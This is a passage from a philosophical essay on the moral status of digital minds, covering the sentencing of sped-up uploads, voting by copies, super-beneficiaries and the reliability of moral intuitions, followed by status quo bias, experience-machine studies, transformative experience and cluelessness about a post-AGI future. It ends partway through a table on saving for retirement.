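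The problem comes from the speed of reproduction, and would also arise if biological humans could reproduce as quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon limit how many they made.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose two principles that would apply to digital minds. Under these principles, two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If an upload is conscious, torturing it is therefore as wrong as torturing a person, though the principles don't imply that a computer can be conscious. They give less guidance when minds differ in speed or number, because it is then unclear what equal treatment would be.

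### Ten years at a thousand times the speed

Suppose a court sentences an upload to ten years in prison, and the upload runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. The prisoner would live through 10,000 years in ten calendar years, but would be free in less than four days if the court meant ten years of experience.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise this problem with a four-year prison sentence. They also state, without arguing for it, that where the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. This principle would help, and it is convincing for pain. If a human and the fast upload are in equal pain, and a technician can help one today and the other tomorrow, the technician should help the upload first, because a day's delay would last nearly three years for it.

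A prison sentence has several purposes, though, and they don't all depend on experience. If the aim is to make the offender suffer in proportion to the crime, the judge should count subjective years. If the aim is to keep a swindler away from the public for ten years, release after four days defeats it, even if those days felt like ten years. A judge might also consider how much of the offender's life the sentence uses up. Ten years is an eighth of an eighty-year human life, but almost nothing to a mind that expects to live for a million years. With human prisoners, the same sentence length serves all these purposes fairly well, so nobody has had to decide which matters most.

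The court could slow the prisoner down to human speed, so that ten years passed both on the calendar and in its experience. But its friends, still running at their usual speed, would live through 10,000 years in that time. Or the court could pause the prisoner for ten years. That would protect the public, but the prisoner would experience nothing, and many victims would feel that it had not been punished.

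Some legal principles would adapt easily. Most people think a suspect should get a hearing quickly. A weekend in a cell would last more than five years for this upload, so the court could apply the same principle by holding the hearing within minutes.

### Two million new voters

Suppose a state has a million voters, and one of them, a digital citizen, makes two million copies of itself. The original and its copies have 2,000,001 of the 3,000,000 votes. They will win every election as long as they agree, and at first they will agree about nearly everything.

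"One person, one vote" works partly because nobody can manufacture adults. A human who wanted to win elections this way would have to raise an enormous family, wait about eighteen years, and hope that the children didn't vote for the other side. The digital citizen needs only enough money for the computers. At least four familiar principles then conflict:

- Every adult citizen should have an equal vote.
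- People may decide for themselves whether to reproduce.
- A person's rights shouldn't depend on how they came to exist.
- Nobody should be able to buy an election.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop people from gaining votes that way, perhaps by making them share their voting power with their copies. In a group of about two million, each member would then have about half a millionth of a vote. That seems fair on the first day, when they all think alike. Twenty years later they might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and many might detest the original, but each would still have almost no say in the laws they had to obey.

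The state could limit copying instead, or make new copies wait before they could vote. Limits on copying restrict a freedom that humans have, and a waiting period only delays the takeover unless the copies come to disagree.

Supporters of democracy value equal votes for more than one reason. A vote lets someone protect their own interests, and counting votes combines many people's independent judgements. Among humans, both reasons support equal votes. If the copies are separate people, the first reason supports giving them full votes, but the second does not, because two million fresh copies add nothing to the original's judgement.

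Merging minds may be a harder case than copying them or speeding them up. A commenter in *LINK*, a forum thread about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's paper, pointed out that we already have quite good metaphors for speed and copying, and thought human analogies would really start to fail when minds merge. If the two million copies combined into one mind that remembered being all of them, it would be hard to say how many votes that mind should have.

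### Deleting a copy

Suppose an upload makes a copy of itself to do an hour's work, and its owner then deletes the copy. You could think of this as forgetting an hour, as patients do after some sedatives, which few people consider a tragedy. You could also think of it as killing someone who has an identical twin, and nobody thinks a surviving twin excuses murder. Deletion seems more like forgetting if the copy has existed for an hour, and more like killing a twin if it has lived its own life for thirty years. There is no obvious point between those ages at which deletion becomes killing.

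Shulman and Bostrom note that if companies treated digital minds as they now treat software, they would constantly erase old versions to make room for better ones. Enormous numbers of minds that could think like adults and live for centuries would die within days. If it is especially unfair to die young when others live long, these minds would have a strong claim to the resources they need to keep running.

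### Minds with stronger claims than ours

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible. The monster gains more from everyone else's sacrifices than they lose, so the theory seems to require that we all be sacrificed to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like it, which they call a *super-beneficiary*, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

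They list nine ways this could happen, several of them quite ordinary. Digital minds may be cheap to run and don't get ill. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Faster minds would also fit more life into each year.

Other possibilities are more speculative. Evolution limits human pleasure through boredom, tolerance and satiety, which engineers could leave out of digital minds. Our worst pains may also be stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal improves its chances of reproducing nearly as much. Engineers might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human pain.

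Not every item on the list describes a being we should care about. Someone could create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would be permanently satisfied. If well-being consists in getting what you want, a billion of these minds would improve the world. Anyone who doubts that they would has a reason to doubt that theory of well-being.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper confuses one being whose claim outweighs ours with many beings whose claims do so together. The difference matters for intuitions. A billion digital minds with ordinary needs would pose the same kind of problem as a very large number of poor people, though on an unfamiliar scale. A single mind whose pleasure outweighed the needs of a whole city would be much stranger. Many people deny that one individual's gain could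 ever justify such losses, but they could still accept the combined claims of the billion.

Those ordinary claims are enough to create problems for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a state spends $20 billion a year on a basic income, giving each of its million citizens $20,000. If two million copies of digital minds also qualify, the payment falls to about $6,700. If a billion do, it falls to about $20, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human. Paying humans more would avoid this, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments for privilege to justify racial oppression. A government might say that it owes more to members of its own community, just as governments now spend more on their citizens than on foreigners. But an AI that had worked in the local hospital for years might belong to the community more than a human stranger abroad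 would.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the danger of such claims as a reason not to create these beings. People who think it is good to add happy lives to the world would see not creating them as an immense loss.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It could also be very good for humans, because digital minds might make the world vastly richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% would be a hundred times what humanity has today. If they grew only a thousandfold, it would be a tenth, so humans would need enormous growth to benefit.

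The bargain also depends on the majority keeping its word. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing the new minds to want to protect humans. Most people think an arrangement is fairer if everyone agrees to it, but that intuition developed when nobody could design what the other side wanted. We would be suspicious of parents who engineered their children to be content with a small inheritance. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to nature. That is a reason to allow the design, but it doesn't make the minds' agreement good evidence that the bargain is fair.

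*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that it won't always be appropriate to apply current human norms to digital minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that this doesn't go far enough, and accuses Bostrom and Shulman of adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories won't survive an intelligence explosion. This applies the discontinuity view to ethics. The view is plausible for the category of a separate individual, which would be very hard to apply to minds that split and merge. It is much less plausible for suffering, since an experience can be terrible even if nobody can say how many individuals are having it.

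### Whether far-fetched cases prove anything

Philosophers invented cases about duplicated and divided people long before anyone expected to build digital minds, and they disagree about what such cases can prove. In 2011 Jakob Elster wrote about how outlandish an imaginary case may be. One objection to impossible cases is that moral principles are for use in this world, so it doesn't matter what they imply in an impossible one. If AI makes such a case real, that objection no longer applies, because a court, for example, will have to decide how to treat a defendant who has been copied.

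The more serious objection is that we judge remote cases badly. In *Real people*, Wilkes (1988) argues that thought experiments about personal identity give inconclusive and unconvincing results. Beck writes in *Transplant Thought-Experiments* that Wilkes and Marya Schechtman think some of these cases seem to support a theory only because they lack detail. The voting example leaves out who pays for the computers, whether the copies can own property and how quickly they diverge, and each of these details might change a sensible person's answer.

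Beck thinks it is a serious mistake to discount such cases, and Muñoz-Corcuera (2017), in *Thought experiments in personal identity*, calls Wilkes's position "deeply problematic". *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) borrows the distinction between internal and external validity from social science. An experiment has internal validity if it tests what it is supposed to test, and external validity if its result holds outside the experiment. Imaginary cases can lack either kind, but the paper argues that this isn't a decisive objection to using them.

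The voting example is detailed enough to show that equal votes can give a terrible result when people can manufacture voters, but it would be a poor basis for a constitution for digital citizens.

### Greene's camera

The psychologist Joshua Greene offers a general reason to distrust intuitions about new problems. He told the website Edge that the human brain is like a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. In moral thinking, the automatic settings are emotional reactions, which are quick and usually work well. The manual mode is deliberate reasoning, which is slow and easy to get wrong but can handle unusual problems.

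In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2015), Greene argues that automatic reactions are reliable only if trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or personal experience. When none of these has given us enough experience with a problem, he writes, it would be "a cognitive miracle" if our moral instincts were reliably good, so we should rely less on them and more on reasoning. Digital minds are a clear example, since no human has yet dealt with a person who has been copied.

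Greene also thinks the argument favours consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. His evidence comes from cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene associates refusing to push the man with automatic emotion, and flipping the switch with reasoning about harms and benefits.

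Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that we should assess a judgement by whether we can justify it, wherever it came from. The philosopher Warren Quinn, for example, argues that someone who pushes the man treats him as material for a plan, which is wrong among free and equal people. If that is a good reason, it remains good even if the first reaction was a reflex, whereas a judgement that nobody can find a good reason for was already doubtful without the evidence from brain scans.

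This is a strong reply for judgements that philosophers have examined for centuries. It helps less with digital minds, because we often have a reaction but no developed justification for it. If deleting an hour-old copy feels harmless, Lott's advice is to look for the reason. Until we find one, Greene's warning still applies, because the feeling alone is weak evidence.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks what makes a problem unfamiliar, and whether moral problems can be divided into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Cases involving digital minds often have features of both kinds. If a sped-up upload is in pain, the pain is familiar but the speed is not. Greene's argument gives us reason to doubt our feeling about how urgent the case is, but not our judgement that pain is bad.

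We also cannot reject every intuition and rely on reasoning alone, because reasoning needs premises. A utilitarian who says that humanity should give everything to super-beneficiaries starts from the judgement that well-being is good, which does not come from an experiment. Someone who finds the conclusion monstrous might be biased towards their own species or the status quo, but they might also have noticed something the theory leaves out. Without any intuitions, we would have no way to test the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* lists a "regress challenge" of this kind among the objections to discrediting intuitions.

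The usual alternative is reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Stoner and Swartwood (2017) argue in *Fanciful Examples* that general objections to far-fetched cases fail once we consider their role in this process. For digital minds, a sensible version of the process would give more weight to judgements that don't depend on facts about human bodies.

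### Which evaluative intuitions are most exposed

We can test an intuition by asking which facts had to be true for it to work, and whether digital minds would change them.

| Intuition | Fact about humans that it relies on | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering is bad | None about bodies, speed or numbers | Low |
| Like cases deserve like treatment | None, though it is harder to say which cases are alike | Low |
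| Killing is wrong | Each person exists only once | Medium |
| If people willingly agree, the deal is fair | Nobody designed what they want | High |
| Ten years is about right for this crime | Everyone experiences a year at the same rate | High |
| People may have as many children as they like | Children take years and a great deal of work | High |
| One person, one vote | Nobody can manufacture adult voters | High |
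| Anyone who talks like a person has feelings like one | Only beings with human brains could talk like that | High |

The first and last rows concern the same experiences. We can be confident that suffering is bad and still be very poor at recognising it in a machine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that an artificial mind might reason and behave like a person without feeling anything. A digital mind could also be in agony without a face or a voice to show it. Human sympathy depends on such signs, so we could end up protecting programs that feel nothing and ignoring others that suffer. We would need a theory of consciousness to know which programs can suffer.

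Bostrom and Yudkowsky's distinction makes the changes in the lower rows seem fairly manageable, since we could revise the everyday rule and keep the principle behind it. That is enough for the prompt hearing. "One person, one vote" is harder because it rests on two principles, that everyone who has to obey the law should have a real say in it and that nobody should be able to buy a majority. Human biology has allowed us to have both. A state whose citizens can copy themselves at will would have to give up some of one to keep the other, and we can't tell from our present intuitions which one to compromise.

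## Whether we can judge a future that is good but strange

A future might go well by almost any ordinary measure and still contain little of what people now care about. Katja Grace described her dread of such a future in *The other side of the tidal wave*, a short 2023 essay. She put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10–20%, but she felt worse than that risk alone would make her feel, because she found it hard to imagine life going well even for the survivors. She thought superhuman AI might end or badly disrupt many things she liked, such as writing, explaining things, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be useful to one another. She didn't trust that the replacements would be good, or that anyone could reverse the change.

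One reader suspected status quo bias, a preference for how things are now only because they are that way. This reader said that the essay would read much the same if it were about the industrial revolution, and that most people would rather live now than in the Middle Ages. Another reader shared Grace's distress, and a world where machines gradually took over every human skill seemed worse to them than dying suddenly. Grace thought people would be less cheerful if they imagined a nearer and smaller change, such as having to move to New York, though someone replied that they might quite enjoy living there.

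Suppose nobody dies, everyone is rich, and new things replace almost everything in a person's life. Someone who dreads this future may have noticed a real loss or may only dislike the unfamiliar. They may also doubt, as Grace does, that the future would be as good as described.

### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but he defended one kind of conservatism in *Rescuing Conservatism*, a 2011 essay published after his death. He thought we should cherish the particular valuable things that already exist, as well as care about how much value the world contains. On his view, a museum would have a reason not to destroy a good painting in exchange for a slightly better one. Cohen also thought that people can reasonably value a thing because of their own history with it, as he valued a pencil eraser he had used for decades and didn't want to replace with a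 better one.

On this view, Grace's reluctance could be reasonable even if every replacement were an improvement. Suppose two million people speak a language, AI systems create a richer one, and all the speakers' children switch to it. Eventually no one would understand the old jokes and songs, and Cohen would count that as a loss whether or not anyone missed them.

Cohen's conservatism gives us a reason to keep valuable things, but a large enough gain can outweigh that reason. It gives no reason to keep malaria or unjust laws, and it doesn't count against adding new things alongside the old ones. People born after the change would have the same reason to preserve their own strange languages and friendships. Cohen's argument therefore shows that something valuable would be lost in the transition, but not that the world before it was better.

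### What becomes pointless

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world where technology can do nearly everything physically possible. Bostrom argues that much of leisure would lose its point in such a world, as work would. This challenges the usual answer to worries about job loss, which is that people would have more time for leisure. Many people jog to stay fit, but a drug could make them just as fit. Some enjoy choosing furniture, but a machine could choose pieces they would like more. Parents could no longer assume that their children were better off with them than with a robot.

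He finds that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They would also still have some purposes because of other people's wishes. If you promised a dying friend that you would look after her garden yourself, a robot couldn't keep the promise for you.

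A chess player who replied to Grace offered some evidence for this. Grandmasters beat this player at least nine times in ten, and programs running on a phone beat the grandmasters. The player enjoys chess more than before, because the programs explain what went wrong in each game. But chess is a game, and its players never needed the result for anything else. Another reader said that discovery would feel corrupted if the answer were already available to anyone who asked. Agreeing not to look up the answer wouldn't help a mathematician who wants to be the first to know it.

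Being needed is probably the hardest of these goods to replace, because it depends on someone else lacking something. Losing it is a real loss, but one that usually comes with a larger gain. A cancer doctor may find deep meaning in her work, but nobody thinks we should keep cancer for her sake.

### Agreeing to every step

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues in the post *What's your P(WEIRD)?* that an AI that obeys people could still lead them to a future they would now reject. He expects superintelligence to bring drugs, gene editing and brain implants that can change what people want. The AI would then serve desires it had helped create. He compares this to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and telling the car to go wherever the vane points.

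Even if a majority endorsed each change before it happened, society could end up with values that overlap very little with ours. If each of fifty changes preserved 95% of what people cared about before it, only about 8% would be left at the end ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). Dearnaley puts the chance of such an outcome at roughly 50%, but he doesn't derive the number.

A commenter objected that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee this and prevent it. That is plausible if the AI serves the considered wishes of the people who built it, but Dearnaley assumes that it serves whoever is alive at the time. His scenario is a form of value drift, and our disapproval doesn't prove that the later values would be wrong. Still, the scenario shows why we can't settle whether a future is good just by asking its inhabitants, since someone might have edited them to be delighted with it.

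### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an error of judgement. Their evidence includes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the group with reliable service preferred what they had, and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the other group, 58% preferred what they had and 6% preferred the more reliable service.

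The test works as follows:

1. Take something that can increase or decrease, and a proposed change to it that seems bad overall.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If that also seems bad, ask for a reason why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If nobody can give one, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that very few possible levels can be the best in their neighbourhood, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

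For example, suppose AI would let people earn their present living by working 25 hours a week instead of 35, and someone objects that work gives life structure and purpose. We can ask whether a 45-hour week would be better still. If not, the objector has to explain why 35 hours is about right. Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of explanation. Evolution might have adapted us to the present level, but that is implausible because the working week has changed so much since the nineteenth century. The transition might be too disruptive or expensive, but it happens once and the benefit continues. The change might be risky, but uncertainty is a reason to refuse only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Or the change might turn us into different people, though ten more free hours a week would hardly do that.

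The test is much weaker if AI reduces the working week to nothing. Someone might think that 15 hours would be ideal, and that no work at all would be worse than 35 hours. This person wants to change the status quo but can still coherently object to full automation. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include the best one.

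They also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a crop disease is about to raise the working week from 35 hours to 45, and we introduce robots to keep it at 35. Years later the disease dies out, so the week will fall to 25 hours if we keep the robots. If we wouldn't scrap them to return to 35 hours, it was probably good to have them even without the disease. This test includes the costs and risks of changing, since we weigh them when we decide whether to scrap the robots. In Bostrom and Ord's own example, a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, and they ask whether we would add more once it began to disappear. That sounds absurd partly because poisoning people is horrible. A person could more easily vote to scrap some robots, and anyone who would honestly do so has passed the test.

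Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting its challenge. Most of what Grace fears losing also doesn't fit the test well. Replacing your friends with other companions isn't an increase or a decrease in anything, so there is no opposite change to consider. Nebel (2015) argues that, on Cohen's view, it can be rational to favour the status quo in some cases, because we would have a reason to favour valuable things that already exist over ones that merely could. That would justify keeping a friendship, but not keeping a 35-hour week merely because we already have it.

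### Leaving the experience machine

Nozick, who invented the utility monster, also imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted for the rest of your life. You would believe you were writing a great novel or falling in love, and forget that you had plugged in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another chose to stay in reality. Philosophers long took this preference as strong evidence that people value more than how their lives feel from the inside.

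In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe de Brigard reversed the story. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that someone had connected them to such a machine by mistake, that their whole life so far had come from it, and that they could now leave or stay. Each of the three versions was given to 24 students.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
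|---|---|
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 54% |

De Brigard explains the results by status quo bias, and thinks it also explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13% from the prison group, which makes the reversal look much stronger than it was, since most people would avoid prison whether or not they valued reality. If people cared only about keeping the life they knew, nearly everyone in the other two groups should have chosen to stay. The groups were also so small that the difference between 50% and 54% is one student.

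The Monaco result is still surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested whether relationships affect the choice. When he asked 140 Americans whether the best thing for them would be to enter a machine permanently, 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already decided to enter machines of their own and would be out of reach, and 68% said yes. Much of the preference for reality may therefore be a preference for the particular people in it, which looks more like Cohen's attachment than a mistake.

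An earlier study by Weijers tried to remove the bias more directly. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. Support for reality was 40 percentage points lower than with Nozick's original story. Weijers attributed 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to making neither life the status quo. Nearly half of the participants still preferred reality, so bias seems to explain only part of people's reluctance.

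In Weijers's study, 34% of the participants who refused the machine appeared to reject a condition of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People who hear about a wonderful world after AGI may likewise say they wouldn't want it when they mean that they don't expect it to be wonderful, which is a prediction about AI rather than a judgement about the good life.

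### How badly people predict their own feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. In a 1998 study, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students in the American Midwest and southern California. Students in both regions expected Californians to be happier, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives. People who imagine living somewhere else seem to think mainly about what is different there, such as the weather, and forget how much of daily life would stay the same.

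People also underestimate how well they would adapt. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues repeatedly recorded the moods of 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people, even though healthy people expected dialysis to make them miserable.

Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers ask the questions. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when researchers ask people how they will feel after an event, people often answer with how they will feel about the event. If the researchers later ask about feelings in general, the forecast looks too extreme. In her group's studies of an election and an exam, people accurately predicted their feelings about the event itself. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied that plenty of evidence for the error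 remained.

People may also underestimate how much they themselves will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people in which adults of all ages thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change little in the next ten. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band from ten years ago. Most of the evidence came from comparing one age group's predictions with an older group's memories, so some of the gap could come from people exaggerating how much they had changed. A 2019 study of life satisfaction by Harris and Busseri, which followed the same people over time, did not find this effect. The original studies had measured personality, values and tastes, so the later result mostly limits how widely the finding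 applies.

This research gives us much more reason to discount "I would be miserable there" than "something valuable would be gone". Dialysis patients have adapted well, but in other studies they say they would give up years of life to have healthy kidneys again, so they still think they lost something important. The research also concerns ordinary changes, after which people keep the same kind of brain and live among others like themselves. We don't know how well people would adapt if nobody needed them for anything.

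### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that with some experiences the difficulty goes deeper than inaccurate forecasts. She imagines that you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful in a way that no human can understand. Then again, they are vampires. Her argument has roughly these steps:

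1. To choose rationally, you need some idea of how good each outcome would be for you.
2. For some experiences, you can't know what they are like until you have had them.
3. Some of these also change what you most care about.
4. So you can't work out their value in advance by imagining them, and it is unclear whether your old preferences or your new ones should decide.

Paul thinks having a first child is often like this. She suggests asking instead whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become.

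A common reply is that you don't have to imagine the experience yourself, because you can ask people who have had it or read surveys of them. Paul answers that if you let the statistics decide, you are no longer choosing by your own view of what matters. But people accept such advice about medicines without feeling that they have betrayed themselves, so the common reply works fairly well for parenthood. It fails for a world after AGI, because nobody has lived in one.

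Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats the problem as one of uncertainty. If you don't know how much you would value an outcome, you can assign probabilities to the possible values. You can also give weight to the preferences of both your present and your future self. Suppose you score your present life at 8 out of 10 and the strange one at 4, but would score the strange one at 9 once you were used to it. If both selves count equally, the strange life averages 6.5, and the calculation favors staying as you are. If the later self gets nine tenths of the weight, perhaps because it will live much longer, the strange life scores 8.5, and the calculation favors choosing it. This method makes a decision possible, but people can still disagree about the weights. It would also favor a technology that did nothing except make people give higher scores.

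Elizabeth Harman argues that being glad about a decision later doesn't show that it was a good one. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably love the child and be glad that she had it. The decision may still have been a bad one, because her gladness comes from her attachment to that child and would have followed whether or not the decision was good. For the same reason, the gladness of people in a strange future would be weak evidence that their future was good.

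Paul's argument is strongest when applied to a life as a whole. Someone about to become a vampire may not know what it will be like to crave blood, but they can know that the people they feed on will be worse off.

### Concrete and sublime utopias

Carlsmith's essay on utopia, *Actually possible* (2021), contrasts concrete pictures of a good future with sublime ones. Concrete pictures show recognisable things, such as healthy people, beautiful cities and long evenings with friends. We can understand them, but they often seem bland or slightly suffocating. Sublime pictures suggest that the best futures would be better than anything we can describe. Carlsmith thinks both can be useful, and that our own best moments give us some evidence of how much better life could be.

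The contrast may explain why people dread futures that would be good. An essay leaves out nearly everything that would make a life absorbing, so readers compare a brief description with the full detail of their own lives. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point with a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, who are debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. They might foresee better ways to find food, but not music or jokes. They would also fail to foresee nuclear weapons, so the example shows that they would miss a great deal, but it doesn't give a reason for optimism.

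Anyone can claim that a future is too wonderful for us to understand, including someone promoting a bad one. If two groups propose incompatible futures and both make this claim, it doesn't help us choose between them.

### What a present person can still judge

We can judge some parts of a strange future without understanding the rest. If nobody in it starves or is tortured, that counts in its favour even if we don't know what its inhabitants do all day. We can also ask whether each thing we value would have to end. Curing cancer, for example, would end the need for cancer doctors, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop speaking Welsh.

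Comparisons are also easier when two futures differ in only one way. Some philosophers now replace Nozick's question with a choice between two lives that feel exactly the same, one in reality and one in a machine. This avoids status quo bias and worries about faulty equipment. In one test by Rowland, more than 90% of people said a stranger should choose the real life, though they couldn't answer that the two were equally good. We can make similar comparisons between strange futures. We might not know whether it is good for people to merge their memories, but we can still prefer a world where they understand what they are agreeing to over one where somebody deceives them.

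Someone who can try a new life and then return needs to know much less in advance. One reader suggested to Grace that superintelligent AI could build a separate civilisation somewhere remote and invite people to join. That would protect some of what she values, but people who stayed behind may still lose friends who chose to leave. In Weijers's second version, nobody had to enter a machine, yet most people thought they should enter one once everyone they loved had done so.

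It is much harder to say whether a whole life that is strange to us would be better than a good life now, or how much better. People can reasonably disagree about this even if they accept the same predictions and have corrected for the same biases, because they may give different weight to what already exists and to the preferences of the people they would become.

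## What to do now if intuitions may fail

People have to save, vote and give to charity before anyone knows whether AI will transform the world. Even a one-in-five chance that it will might change a pension plan or a charity's budget. Some people may be tempted to say there is no point in worrying about the consequences of AI because nobody can foresee them.

### Uncertainty and safety

The economist Tyler Cowen defended a version of this response in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He thinks nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", protected by American power and untouched by radical technological change. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He advises "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also suspects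 that long arguments about AI drift towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a working future society. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied that it is a fallacy to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we wouldn't know what it would do, but that shouldn't reassure us. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want to do, such as buy uranium or convert us to their religion, but that wouldn't reduce the chance of their killing us to 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

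Past cases don't settle the matter either. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since farming, and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its less intelligent ancestor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is questionable as natural history, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which past cases we compare AI to.

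Cowen's best point is that we can't keep the world as it is, so we face radical uncertainty whatever we do. If so, uncertainty alone is no reason either to stop AI or to go ahead. To decide between them, Cowen mentions the benefits of cheap intelligence and the chance to prolong American leadership, but those are forecasts about a future that he says nobody can foresee.

Alexander also goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Extinction would get 50% if we divided the future into extinction and survival, but a third if we divided it into extinction, poverty and wealth. He reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about the arguments, without relying on this rule.

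Whether ignorance should worry us depends on what usually happens in similar situations. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) contrasts "default-success" scenarios, where accidents are rare, with "default-failure" ones, where they are the norm. Decades of engineering have made flying safe, so a passenger who knows nothing about a particular flight should expect to land safely, but a passenger on an inventor's first flying machine should expect a crash. Disagreements about AI are partly about which of these it resembles.

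### When unknown effects cancel out

Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Acts that affect who is born have consequences for as long as there are people, and nobody can foresee most of them. Lenman thought this was a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their total consequences.

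A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Suppose you do someone a favour worth 1 unit, and there is an even chance that it eventually leads to a gain or a loss of a million units. The expected value is still 1:

$$1 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1$$

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for what she calls simple cluelessness, where we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay some drivers and might change which children they later have. But it is just as plausible that the delay will prevent a tyrant from being born as that it will produce one.

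The reply fails for complex cluelessness, where we have particular reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. A charity that saves children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are arguments both that this helps later generations and that it harms them. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. A slight imbalance is enough to outweigh the direct benefit. If the chance of the million-unit gain were 50.001% and the chance of the loss 49.999%, the expected value of the favour would be 21, and with those chances reversed it would be −19.

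Many decisions about AI involve complex cluelessness, where there are strong reasons on both sides. For example, slowing development would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it might also let less careful developers catch up. Vaintrob and West's rule is to count effects after transformative AI as roughly zero by default. This works well when our ignorance is simple, but in cases like this one, using zero means guessing that the opposing reasons roughly cancel out.

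### Saving for old age

Saving is an easier case, because most of the effects fall on one person. Suppose a forty-year-old can spend $1,000 now or save it. Let spending it now be worth 1 to her. If the world stays ordinary, saving it is worth 1.5, because the money will grow and she will need it more when she can't work. Let *p* be the probability that AI transforms the world before she retires, and *v* the value to her of the saved money in that world. The expected value of saving is:

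$$V = (1-p) \times 1.5 + p \times v$$

She should save if *V* is more than 1.

| Chance of transformation (*p*) | Savings worth nothing (*v* = 0) | Savings worth the usual amount (*v* = 1.5) | Savings worth a great deal (*v* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.5 | 3.35 |
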